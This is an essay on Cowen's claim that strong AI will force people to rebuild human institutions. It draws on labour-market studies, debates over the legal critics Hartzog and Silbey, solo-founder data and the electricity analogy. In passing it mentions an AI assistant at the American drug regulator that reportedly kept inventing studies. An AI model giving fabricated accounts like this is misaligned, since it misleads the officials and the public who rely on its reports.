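# Rebuilding Institutions after Artificial General Intelligence, and What Would Remain of Human Meaning

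## What Cowen claimed and what the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as skilled people. Modern societies developed on the assumption that only people could do that work. Employers pay salaries for it, schools spend a decade or more preparing children for it, and governments raise much of their revenue by taxing the income from it. AI that does the same work cheaply would strain these arrangements, and people would have to repair or replace them.

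The economist Tyler Cowen, who teaches at George Mason University and co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, holds that strong AI will force people to rebuild all human institutions, and that this work will give them more meaning than they can comfortably bear. This is nearly the opposite of the usual worry that AI will leave people well fed, idle and without a purpose. Critics could dispute either claim. Most institutions may need only modest repairs, or people may find little meaning in the rebuilding because machines do most of it.

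### The talk at Google DeepMind

Cowen made the argument in a talk at the AI company Google DeepMind in London on 8 July 2026, to an audience that included many philosophers. The transcript, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), begins with the ship of Theseus, an old puzzle in which sailors replace a ship's planks one at a time until none of the original timber remains. Philosophers ask when, if ever, it became a different ship. Cowen suggests that institutions may change in the same way, so that nobody can name the day the old one ended. He sees AI similarly, as a continuum of ability with no single point at which a machine becomes AGI. He therefore doubts that AGI is a well-defined concept, though he accepts that very powerful AI is coming.

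The comparison fails in one respect. A new plank has the same shape as the old one, so the ship stays much as it was, whereas Cowen's own examples are of people tearing something down and putting up something different. In Buffalo, New York, he finds the buildings from before 1940 gorgeous and the post-war ones, mostly parking structures and banks, horrible. Baron Haussmann pulled down most of medieval Paris in the nineteenth century to make room for boulevards, and people still disagree about whether that was an improvement. If Americans had to write their constitution again today, Cowen says, he would "run away screaming", since modern constitutions seem to be 250 pages long. These are anecdotes, and they rest partly on one man's taste in architecture, but they do show that a rich country with plenty of skilled builders can rebuild badly, which is enough for his argument. He calls the coming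 reconstruction the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken, and his first question is how well people will do it.

His nearest example is the lobbies, charities and think tanks around Washington. One of them, the Institute for Progress, had advertised for one person to do, with AI's help, as much work as a whole think tank once did. Cowen thought this was probably possible already. He told his hosts that their company would need rebuilding as well. He expected all this to take more than a year or two, because it involves people, and people are slow.

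Cowen predicts a surplus of meaning near the start of the talk, and he explains why after the passage on rebuilding. He says AI has made him busier. People who learn the new tools early gain an advantage over those who wait, so the reward for working hard right now is unusually high, even though AI could in principle give people more free time. He expects the free time to arrive eventually, but at 64 he does not expect to see it himself. In the meantime people will have to keep up with new models and argue over new rules, and the ones he admiringly calls "AI maniacs" will throw themselves into it. He says the problem will be how to cope with all the meaning. But he uses "meaning" alongside "drama", "stakes" and "exhaustion", and a person can have plenty of all three without thinking that life is going well.

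The rest of the talk briefly covers particular parts of life. Cowen expects fewer professional intellectuals, lower status for universities, more reward for charisma and physical presence, and many home-made additions to existing religions. He also expects many people to gather data for AI systems and take part in experiments, and he foresees long political quarrels about where legitimate authority lies when AI companies have become indispensable to governments. He thinks the net effect of strong AI is likely to be good, though he advises being "broadly agnostic" about any change this large. The transcript does not include the philosophers' answers because Cowen cut the audience's questions and comments before publishing it, as he explained in *My talk at DeepMind*, a post on his blog.

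Cowen does not expect mass unemployment. He argues that many jobs will still require a human being, and he appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that a weaker producer still has useful work where its disadvantage is smallest, as long as the stronger producer has limited capacity. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a similar argument the same month at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but that the jobs of the future will be radically different. Other economists see a greater risk of unemployment. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths to 2030, and in the most extreme, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

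### How the claim took shape

Cowen had been working towards this position for more than a year. On 12 May 2025 the American online magazine The Free Press published "AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?", an essay he wrote with Avital Balwit, chief of staff to the head of the AI company Anthropic. (Balwit was giving her own views, not the company's.) The magazine's editor, Bari Weiss (2025), in *Join Bari Weiss, Tyler Cowen, and Avital Balwit to Talk AI*, called its subject the most profound identity crisis humanity has ever faced. Rainie (2025), in *The mixed impact AI systems will have*, picked out the essay's questions, including what is special about human minds and what is left for our species to do.

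The essay was more personal than the later talk. In passages Cowen reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *How will AI change what it means to be human?* (2025), Balwit writes that she used to pride herself on producing 2,000 words an hour, and that this skill is now obsolete. She still wrote better than the models but expected them to overtake her soon. She sometimes took hard questions to the AI instead of her partner, whose brilliance was a large part of why they were together. Cowen, who was 63 and tenured, did not fear for his job, but he asked himself every day how to avoid "riding off the slow decay of a system that cannot last". The institutional theme already appears in the word "system", but the 2025 essay was mainly about what people stood to lose.

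A year later, Cowen turned to the difficulties of adjusting to AI. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a speech he gave in New York in May 2026, in which he said that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment. He estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the American economy, chiefly government, higher education, healthcare and non-profits, would be very slow to adjust, so he forecast that AI would raise annual growth only from 2 to 2.5 per cent. He said the people most at risk were lawyers, consultants and finance partners who had spent decades building elite credentials, and that they would suffer more from losing status than the winners would enjoy their gains.

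Cowen's May speech in New York and his July talk in London fit together only loosely. If nearly half of the economy barely changes, rebuilding all institutions must take a long time, and much of the exhausting drama will fall on people in the other half. The mood also differs. In New York Cowen told his listeners that they would at times feel disoriented and demoralised, while in London, about seven weeks later, he told his hosts that they would be drenched in meaning. Both may be true of the same person in the same week, but someone who doubts the cheerful description can cite Cowen's own earlier remarks as evidence against it.

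Cowen also has ties to the AI industry. On 28 April 2025, two weeks before his essay with Balwit came out, Anthropic (2025) named him as one of the first members of its Economic Advisory Council, a group of economists who advise the company on AI's effects on labour markets and growth. Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the unemployment scenarios above, is also a member, so the council does not hold its members to one view. Cowen also disagrees with some people at Anthropic. In London he said that those he knows there who expect the whole transformation within a year or two are very wrong. His ties are a reason to check his optimism against other people's work, but hardly a reason to ignore it.

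### Institutions and organisations

The claim that people must rebuild "all human institutions" depends heavily on what "institution" means. Economists mostly follow the economic historian Douglass North, who defined institutions in his 1993 Nobel prize lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, as the "humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". He included formal constraints such as laws and constitutions, informal ones such as norms of behaviour and conventions, and the ways people enforce both. An institution in this sense is a lasting set of rules and expectations that organises what people do, such as wage work or the court system.

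North compared institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to the players. Organisations are groups of people with a common purpose, such as firms, trade unions, political parties, churches and schools. The rules determine which organisations form. If they reward piracy, he observed, pirate organisations will come into existence, and if they reward production, firms will. Everyday speech blurs the distinction by using words like "university" for both. Stanford is an organisation, while the arrangement of degrees, examinations and tenure that it shares with thousands of other universities is an institution.

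Cowen does not separate changes to the players from changes to the rules. The think tank with a staff of one is a new kind of player, and so would be a Google DeepMind that used AI for work its employees do now. Neither needs a new rule. A rewritten constitution would change the rules, and so would his proposal that the law should let people use data locked up in bankrupt companies. Rules are harder to change because new rules and norms need the agreement, or at least the acquiescence, of people who may benefit from the old ones, whereas a manager can reorganise a firm in a few months and competitors will copy whatever works. North warned that formal rules usually serve the interests of those with the bargaining power to write them, and he described economic change as incremental, the sum of choices that individuals make every day. On his account, institutions usually change without the kind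 of overall plan that "rebuilding" suggests.

### What counts as AGI

This section defines AGI as AI that can do most mental work at least as well as skilled people, but other definitions are also in use. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and he expects it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. *A Definition of AGI*, by researchers from some thirty institutions, offers a measurable definition that requires AI to match human cognitive ability.

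Part of the confusion comes from treating how general a system is and how good it is as a single scale. Musser separates the two in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article from September 2026. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were clumsy but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, therefore argues that AGI arrived with those models. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, thinks today's systems still fall short of AGI because a truly intelligent machine would not need to train on the whole internet to learn.

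Company announcements have not settled whether AGI has arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society, a researchers' association, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists.

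*The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) instead defines thresholds such as "minimal AGI" by how AI at that level transforms the economy. This is useful for tracking change, but it would be a poor way to judge Cowen, because the prediction that AGI will transform the economy would be true by definition. A definition based on ability leaves open whether institutions have to change at all. Most of Cowen's claims don't depend on a sharp threshold for AGI, since an institution can come under strain when AI does half of the relevant work well.

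An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with tools, without a person directing each step. A plain chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent can also make tool calls, which let it control computers and even robots, as The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* describes. For example, an agent asked to find out why a program fails might read the files, run tests, change the code and test it again before reporting back. Agents matter more to institutions than chatbots do because rules mostly govern actions, and agents take actions in the world.

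### Why the question has become practical

By December 2026 AI had surpassed the best people in some kinds of mental work. OpenAI released more than seven hundred mathematical papers on 6 October, and a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproven since 1859, followed on 20 November. In *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, the Caltech mathematician Lin Lin (2026) writes that the machines behind these results do mathematics better than any person ever has, but that many experimental scientists feel very differently about their own fields. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) judges that human researchers still set the agenda and make sense of the results, though one of those solving combinatorial conjectures that month was a 16-year-old with a laptop and AI tools she had set up herself. AI agents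 are less dependable at office work. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of such tasks, according to figures that AGI Society collected.

Daily life has changed far less. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, wrote in a note on his group's work that the abilities of agents have grown exponentially while the broader economy seems "almost remarkably unchanged". The gap may be reassuring, or it may mean that pressure on institutions is building faster than they are responding to it. If Hassabis is roughly right about two to three years, legislatures and universities have less time than they normally take over a large reform. In September 2026 Hassabis's company launched the DeepMind Institute, whose founders call for urgent work on what AGI implies for humanity. One of the institute's early essays compares eleven economic policies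 for coping with AGI.

Testing Cowen's claim therefore requires answering two questions. Which institutions break when mental work becomes cheap, and which only need repair? When machines can do most of the thinking, what is left for people to do that they would find worthwhile?

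## How to tell whether an institution needs rebuilding

Cowen gives examples of institutions that he expects people to rebuild, but no rule for identifying them. A rule would help, because rebuilding is expensive and sometimes goes wrong, and some institutions may need little more than new office software when strong AI arrives. No single author proposed the four-step test below, which borrows from the economics of signalling and from two legal scholars who think AI is bad for institutions altogether.

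1. Name what the institution is for.
2. Name the scarce human input it relies on.
3. Work out what happens to the purpose when AI makes that input cheap.
4. Choose whether to leave the institution alone, patch it, replace it or protect it from AI.

### Applying the steps

Naming an institution's purpose is hard because most institutions have several. A university degree teaches people things and also helps employers sort applicants, so AI could improve the teaching and still make degrees useless for sorting. Purposes also become obsolete. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2026) gives the example of the March of Dimes, an American charity that set out to cure polio and turned to birth defects, premature birth and infant mortality once the vaccine had succeeded. The charity's managers noticed that the job was done, but a set of rules can outlive its purpose for decades because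 nobody has the task of checking whether it is still needed.

The scarce input an institution relies on is usually skill, effort, time or consent. Hospitals rely on skill. Employers who ask for written applications rely on effort as a signal, since only people who want the job will take the trouble. People's limited time is often an unnoticed constraint. For example, a town council can promise to answer every objection to a building plan because few residents will spend an evening writing one. Marriages and elections depend on consent. Larger arrangements also have scarce inputs. Wages depend on employers' need for labour, and states perhaps depend on their need for citizens who work and pay taxes.

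When AI makes skill more widely available, it often helps an institution do its job. Hospitals exist to treat the sick, so more good diagnosis helps patients, even if some doctors lose by it. When AI removes the effort of writing a job application, the application becomes less informative, because that effort was what made it informative. When AI saves people time, it also removes a limit on how much they submit, so a council can receive five thousand well-drafted objections, much as research journals now receive a flood of papers. AI cannot supply consent in the same way. It can help someone fake consent or persuade people to give it, but only the people concerned can actually consent.

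Leaving an institution alone is right when its input stays scarce, or when an input that is easier to produce serves its purpose better. This choice also usually lets people intervene later. Patching suits an institution with a sound purpose and one broken part. For example, the council might accept objections only from named residents, and drop the rule if it worked badly. Replacement makes sense when the whole mechanism depended on an input that has become easy to produce, but only if somebody has a better mechanism.

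Protection means a rule that excludes AI or requires human participation. The case for it is strongest where people want human participation for its own sake, or where they could not easily recover what they lost. But people who benefit from an old arrangement will always find reasons to protect it. The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, reviewing Hartzog and Silbey's paper for the online journal Jotwell, recalls the New York typesetters who went on strike against new technology. They failed to stop it, and the strike helped put four newspapers out of business.

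### A worked case: the job application

Firms usually choose among applicants rather than lowering the salary until only one remains. They may have to sort through 250 or more, as a business economist explains in Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence showed how a signal that takes effort can help with the sorting. If able workers find the effort easier than less able ones do, only the able will think it worth making, and employers can infer ability from who makes it.

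*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested whether this still works when AI can write the application. It used internal records from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, roughly in the middle of that period. In April 2023 the site also gave some paying members a button that writes a proposal from the job post and the freelancer's profile.

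Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals on nine criteria. The five criteria about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal, counted double. A proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker scored zero on all five. They also measured the time between each worker opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, the average was only about a minute and a half, but that was enough to distinguish between workers.

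In that period, when the average bid was $149, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another improved the worker's chances as much as a $26 cut in price. Employers had good reason to pay for tailoring, because workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same advantage was worth about $15. Proposals written with the site's button scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, against 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, but a high score no longer predicted that the worker would do the job well. AI had also reduced the time and effort needed to apply, and the average job drew 63 applications instead of 29.

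The records do not show how able each hired worker was, so Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT and estimated workers' abilities and costs from their bids and effort. They then removed the written proposal from the model, leaving employers to judge by price and visible record. In the simulation, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, and average wages fall by 5 per cent. Abler workers tend to have higher costs, so they are hired less often when employers rely more on price. The visible record helps employers little, because characteristics such as reputation on the site explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability.

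The 19 and 14 per cent describe a market in which proposals carry no information at all. The real market had not reached that point in 2024, since employers still gave tailoring some weight. Other work supports the general direction but leaves the size of the harm uncertain:

- Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site and found that the button raised tailoring and callbacks, and that weaker writers' letters improved most. Over six months employers shifted their attention to past work, and Cui and colleagues found no effect on overall matching rates or wages. That is partly compatible with the simulation, because the number of hires can stay the same while less able people get the jobs.
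- Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked at the rival site Upwork. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, workers' skills and experience came to matter less to clients and price came to matter more. The simulation would lead one to expect this, but it could also happen if AI had made workers more alike in quality.

Employers still need to find the right person, but the effort that made job applications useful for this is disappearing. In the simulation, workers lose 4 per cent of their benefit while employers gain slightly, so employers, who decide how to hire, have little reason to change anything. The total benefit to both sides falls by only 1 per cent, which could be a reason to leave things as they are. Employers have already responded by relying on past work, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Workers who had never won a job on the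 site sent about a fifth of all applications after ChatGPT arrived, up from an eighth before.

Requiring applicants to disclose their use of language models might also help. In an experiment reported in *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people. But employers would need a way to check, and those on Freelancer.com cannot see which applicants used the AI writing tool. A short live conversation or a supervised trial task would again require effort from applicants, though it would also take the employer's time. On this evidence, hiring needs repair, and the written application probably needs replacing. The case for replacing it is weaker at firms that already interview everyone they hire, because they relied less on the letter.

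### Whether AI destroys the means of repair

The test depends on people still being able to diagnose and repair institutions. Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, doubt that they will be. They call AI a "death sentence" for civic institutions such as courts, universities and the press, whether it is misused or works as its makers designed it. They value institutions for their ability to adapt without losing people's trust, and argue that AI undermines this ability in particular.

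Hartzog and Silbey start with expertise, arguing that AI harms an institution whether its output is right or wrong. When it is right, staff lose practice and pass on less of their know-how to their successors, and when it is wrong, somebody has to find and fix the mistake. Decisions also suffer, because the rules behind them are hidden in the software. When an insurer's AI filter rejects a medical bill, the patient learns that the cost has gone up but not why. There is also no official left who might refuse to go along. Hartzog and Silbey cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to report a computer warning of American missiles, which turned out to be false. They think an AI system has no reason to take that kind of risk, because nothing can happen to it. They add that people who turn to a chatbot instead of a colleague lose the habit of disagreeing with one another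 and working things out.

If all this is right, Cowen's project is self-defeating, because AI would create the need for rebuilding while wearing out the people who could do it.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replies that Hartzog and Silbey's argument has no stated baseline. According to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he thinks they compare AI with institutions as they ought to function, and that real ones fall well short. For a person who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect help from AI may be no help at all. Perlman is hardly neutral, since his school has embraced AI and he disclosed that the AI model Claude helped him draft the reply, but his objection is a good one. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been fragile for some time and that "Fixes are necessary". Horwitz, who admires their paper, also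 thinks the decline is older than AI, which he compares to an accelerant poured over a house already on fire. He points to 2020, when the publisher of The New York Times gave in to a staff revolt over its opinion page.

Some of their premises are out of date. They write that AI "can only look backwards" and rarely produces original ideas, which is hard to maintain after the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. But their point about accountability doesn't depend on this, because a system that can prove a famous conjecture still has no job to lose if it wrongly rejects a medical bill.

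The weakest part of Hartzog and Silbey's argument is the claim that the damage is inevitable. They note in a footnote that commercial legal databases offered law schools cheap access on condition that the schools trained students on them. Legal academics responded by building free public databases, several of which still operate. The employers on Freelancer.com also adapted within months, if imperfectly. Hartzog and Silbey would answer that safeguards tend to give way when people are in a hurry or have money to make, citing, among other examples, an AI assistant at the American drug regulator that reportedly kept inventing studies. That is a reason to expect many failures, but it doesn't show that every institution must fail.

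Their argument should still affect the choice between patching, replacing and protecting. A reform that dismisses the last people who know how to do a job is very hard to undo, so it needs a stronger justification than one that keeps them on. In Horwitz's similar account of the disagreement, Perlman weighs costs against benefits in the ordinary way, while Hartzog and Silbey urge precaution against a loss that might be permanent.

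### Signs of a bad diagnosis

Probably the easiest mistake is to automate a form whose purpose has gone. Suppose an employer buys software to rank letters that the applicants' software wrote. Both sides have kept the letter and lost the information in it, and if the ranking rewards tailoring it will favour whoever pressed the button. Before automating a document, it is worth finding out what its readers used to learn from it. Several other signs should make one suspicious:

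- The comparison is lopsided. Critics may set real AI against ideal institutions, and enthusiasts may set ideal AI against real ones.
- The purpose is too vague for anything to count as failure. Hartzog and Silbey say that institutions share the purpose of promoting human flourishing, which may be true but does not help anyone decide whether to keep the covering letter.
- Only the total matters. A 1 per cent loss sounds trivial until one sees that the ablest workers get hired 19 per cent less often.
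- The trouble began before AI did, in which case a reform aimed at AI will probably miss the cause.
- Someone has mistaken an organisation for the institution. A newspaper can close without journalism needing new rules.

### Whether "every" institution needs rebuilding

Not every institution needs rebuilding, despite the heading "Rebuilding every institution" in Cowen's transcript. A jury exists partly so that fellow citizens decide the case and take responsibility for the verdict, which a more accurate machine could not do for them. People do not marry to get something that AI could supply more cheaply, and they join running clubs even though cars are faster. Cowen describes another exception. He expects AI to become better than people at debating where legitimate authority lies, but he doubts that people will hand the debate over, and he says "We're going to do it ourselves."

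Even these institutions may need attention. Jurors will have to assess recordings that anyone could have faked. A club depends on people turning up, and AI could draw them away without offering what the club did. Hartzog and Silbey fear this, citing the political scientist Robert Putnam, who documented how Americans withdrew from community life in the last third of the twentieth century. That withdrawal began long before chatbots, and Hartzog and Silbey don't estimate how much AI will add to it. If the effect proves large, clubs would need protection too, though a rule probably could not make people want company.

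If "rebuilding" includes small repairs of this sort, as Cowen's ship of Theseus suggests, his claim is true, but it would have been just as true in 1950, since people are always repairing institutions. His claim is strongest for institutions that use effort as proof of sincerity, or that rely on people being too busy to overwhelm them. Applications, consultations and complaints procedures all work that way, and rebuilding them would occupy many people.

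## Who would do the rebuilding, and how long it would take

Cowen expects people who do not run institutions today to do most of the rebuilding. He contrasts "AI maniacs", who teach themselves the newest tools, with rule-followers, who did well by mastering the old system. He thinks the maniacs will push most of the rule-followers aside, but only over decades, because institutions change slowly.

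### AI maniacs and people who follow the rules

Cowen defines an AI maniac as someone obsessed with working with the latest models, who tries each one as soon as possible and uses them at home as well as at work. He describes a few in a column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The future belongs to AI maniacs*. One man he knows has put cameras around his house so that an AI agent can text him when he isn't drinking enough water. Another, according to a story Cowen found online, cancelled a date to spend more time with the model Claude Fable 5. The maniacs Cowen meets are mostly young and rather ill-mannered. They are sceptical of credentials, since Harvard and Yale are not the places to learn to use AI tools. He believes immigrants are especially likely to be AI maniacs, because they have fewer family connections to rely on and because people willing to change countries tend to be energetic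 and ambitious.

In London, Cowen described a 15-year-old from Long Island who had asked him on a video call for help finding a grant for his company, which makes AI agents. The boy had terrible grades and had not thought about college. Cowen thought his chances of doing very well were reasonably high compared with his peers'.

The people who follow the rules come from good families and very good schools and work in law, finance or consulting. In London, Cowen says, the successful ones commonly earn £1.5 million to £2 million a year. He expects about two-thirds of them to be "toast" over 20 to 25 years, though not to starve. He jokes that the American ones will become mid-level managers at a Houston energy company, on $300,000 a year instead of $1.5 million. Their decline would also affect politics, because they raise money for parties and hold many influential posts. It would hurt London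 more than Houston because London depends on them.

Cowen introduces the two-thirds with the word "say" and gives no calculation for it. The categories also overlap, since a law partner who masters AI agents belongs to both. Cowen expects some lawyers who run companies with AI agents to become richer than today's partners. People who follow the rules are good at learning whatever the system rewards. If employers start rewarding skill with AI, many of these people will acquire it, and Cowen could then count them as maniacs, which would make his prediction that maniacs will win true almost by definition. A testable version would be that the winners will come from outside the elite schools and professions.

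### What the business records show

Cowen's main figure, which he attributes to the payments company Stripe, is that the number of one-person companies earning $10 million or more has doubled in two years. Asia Business Daily's *Why Hire Employees?*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report about Stripe's analysis, reports that this number tripled and that the number earning $1 million doubled. Cowen may have used the growth rate for the $1 million threshold by mistake. Growth rates also mean little without the starting number, since tripling from twenty companies would matter far less to the economy than tripling from two thousand.

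One-person companies are hard to count. Stripe's economists Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank acknowledge in *The age of the solopreneur* (2026) that Stripe cannot tell one-person businesses from employers when they sign up. Until 2022, the US Census Bureau assumed that any business above a certain income had employees. When it raised the thresholds, the count of high-earning businesses without employees rose sharply, so any comparison of census figures across that year partly reflects the new rule.

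The growth in new businesses looks real. Applications to start businesses in the United States began rising faster again in late 2024, while applications from businesses likely to hire stayed fairly flat. In 2020 a government loan programme gave people a reason to register businesses that existed only on paper, but Tedeschi and colleagues find no comparable subsidy now. Since 2017, registrations have also risen by about 40 per cent in Australia, 70 per cent in Finland and 80 per cent in France. Businesses of all sizes that joined Stripe in 2025 were about 30 per cent more likely to take in $1 million within a year than those that joined in 2023.

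It is much less clear how far AI caused this. Cowen concedes that nobody has a firm estimate, though he thinks it "stands to reason" that AI is a main driver. Cloud computing, online shops and freelance platforms had also been making it easier to run a business alone for years (Fortune, 2026). In *Behind the Boom in Solopreneurship*, a survey of new solo owners by the payroll company Gusto, 54 per cent named being their own boss as a top reason and 53 per cent named flexible hours. One in three had hired a contractor in 2024, so a one-person company may have several people working for it. Tran (2026), in *Is the rise of self-employment a positive sign for the economy?*, adds that many new businesses without employees look like part-time second jobs, and that most owners start them out of necessity.

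Separating AI's effect from these causes would take a comparison like the one on Freelancer.com, where only some members had the proposal-writing button. Stripe's records contain no such comparison, but they do show how unequal the results are. Carey (2026), in *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, looked at start-ups set up through Atlas, Stripe's incorporation service. In 2025 the median solo founder's revenue in the first six months was 23 per cent lower than a year earlier, while revenue at the top tenth was 19 per cent higher. Four years ago, founders at the top tenth had about 34 times the median founder's revenue in that period, and by 2025 they had 61 times.

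Cowen would expect this pattern if a small minority used the new tools far better than everyone else. But the median could also fall because starting a company had become easy enough to attract people who were only half trying. Carey's comparison of founders suggests that AI played a limited part. Founders in the top tenth were about twice as likely as median ones to sell "AI-native" products, whose core function depends on an AI model. At the 99th percentile, however, AI-native companies earned nearly the same as others. This weakens the case that AI explains the largest one-person companies, although founders who sell other products may still use AI for all their internal work. After two years, companies in the top tenth with several founders earned 53 per cent more than their solo counterparts.

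Cowen's guess about immigrants gets little support. SUCCESS's *The Solo Entrepreneur Boom* reports that immigrants make up 14 per cent of new solo business owners, close to their share of the American population. This is a weak test, because most solo owners are not AI maniacs. Revenue figures also do not measure how many hours a founder spends with AI, so we cannot tell from them how concentrated heavy use is.

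Cowen told his London hosts that AI has made him busier, and new models now come out so often that he wishes the companies would wait a week. Narayanan spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and new ways of working with AI, and he believes that if he isn't exhausted by evening, he has handed too much to AI. But both men are professors with unusual control over their time. Cowen says that an ordinary office worker who used to spend four hours on a memo now has Claude write it in ten minutes and takes the rest of the time as leisure. Researchers would have to track the same people's hours and health before and after they started using AI to learn which reaction is more common and whether the people who work more burn out.

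### People who refuse

Many people want no part in any of this. Lichtenberg reports Cowen's view that AI polls worst with young people, who have had to revise their hopes of a good career, and that this is why students booed graduation speakers such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. So the generation that supplies most of Cowen's maniacs also seems to like AI least. Both can be true because the maniacs are a small minority, but their main opponents may be people their own age.

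Cowen doubts that resistance to AI can succeed for long. He expects some protectionism and political movements that try to slow or stop AI, but people can do AI work from other countries, and he does not see how a country could keep a more productive technology out of its market for good. This is plausible for software or drafting contracts, but less so for schools, hospitals and courts, which serve people in one place and often answer to a government. These belong largely to the 40 to 50 per cent of the American economy that Cowen expects to adjust very slowly, so people who refuse AI may have the most influence where he already thinks rebuilding will be hardest.

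People can refuse AI for some tasks and still use it for others. Narayanan, who says that AI gives him "superpowers", avoids using it for tasks he has not yet mastered, because he would lose what little skill he has. He also opposes automating peer review, since that would give AI systems control over the direction of research. He warned his fellow AI researchers that the political backlash would grow if they set no clear boundaries on what AI does in their own work. People like him do part of the rebuilding when they decide where AI should not be used. Cowen allows for similar choices in other countries. He expects Americans and Britons to find work helping those countries adopt AI, and in his example Peruvians ask for a version that helps them keep things as they are.

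### Human bottlenecks and half a point of growth

A human bottleneck is a step that stays slow because it needs people's time, consent or approval, however capable the AI is. Narayanan, for example, divides software development into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and being accountable for it. He estimates that the middle part is perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly, the other two-thirds would take as long as before, so the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast, however good the code was.

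Cowen applies much the same reasoning to the whole economy. In *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, an interview with the founder of the software company Sana, he says that people will still have to persuade one another, do physical work, accept legal liability and deal with politics. Changing their jobs takes time too. Cowen calls it a "very tough sell" to tell a 40-year-old that he will keep his job but must relearn all of it. In many fields new firms will have to displace the old ones, which can take a generation.

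Because of these delays, Cowen forecasts that AI will add only half a percentage point to American growth. If the sluggish 45 per cent or so of the economy did not speed up, the rest would have to grow about 0.9 points faster to produce that gain. His precedent is 1995 to 1998, when basic software and better inventory management raised productivity growth by about half a point. He agrees that AI is much better than that software, but he expects roughly the same gain because he thinks the limit is how fast people can adopt a technology.

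One episode can't show that half a point is the most an economy can get. Cowen admits there is "no logical barrier" to a faster change. He says he would raise his estimate immediately if the least efficient institutions rushed to build AI into their work, which he considers highly unlikely. He also says AI arrived about five years sooner than he had predicted in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*.

An economy that grows at 2.5 per cent for 25 years ends up only about 13 per cent larger than one that grows at 2 per cent. Cowen expects two-thirds of the rule-followers to lose their positions over the same period. If he is right about both the growth and the losses, much of the upheaval will consist of people moving up or down relative to one another, with only a modest increase in measured wealth to soften it. He would reply that the measurements miss a lot. When a cure for pancreatic cancer first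 appears, its price falls from infinity to a finite sum, and statisticians have no good way to turn that into a growth rate. He imagines each year feeling fairly normal, and people realising only after thirty years that they live in a different world, as someone might have done between 1895 and 1925.

### Why electricity took forty years

Cowen and Narayanan compare AI with electricity, which took about forty years to transform American industry. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation of the delay in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Edison opened his first public power stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and did not pass half until around 1920.

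In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Factories were often several storeys high to keep the shafts short. Managers placed machines where the shafts could reach them rather than where the work would flow best. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly put one big motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

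The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own electric motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheap, light, single-storey buildings and stop one without stopping the rest. But a steam-powered factory that still made money was not worth pulling down, so many owners waited until they needed a new one. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories. Narayanan adds that employers had to change how they trained, hired and fired workers, and that governments had to write new labour laws.

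On this comparison, an office worker who asks a chatbot to write the usual memo is like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. Sana's founder objected to Cowen that AI had spread far faster than electricity, from almost no knowledge workers to probably more than half of them in two or three years. Use has spread that fast, but most of those workers use AI within their old procedures. A better reason to expect a shorter delay is that reorganising an office seldom requires a new building. AI can also help people redesign their work, which an electric motor could not. Cowen expects the change to take less than forty years but much more than one or two, and Narayanan talks of a couple of decades.

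### Forecasts of a much faster change

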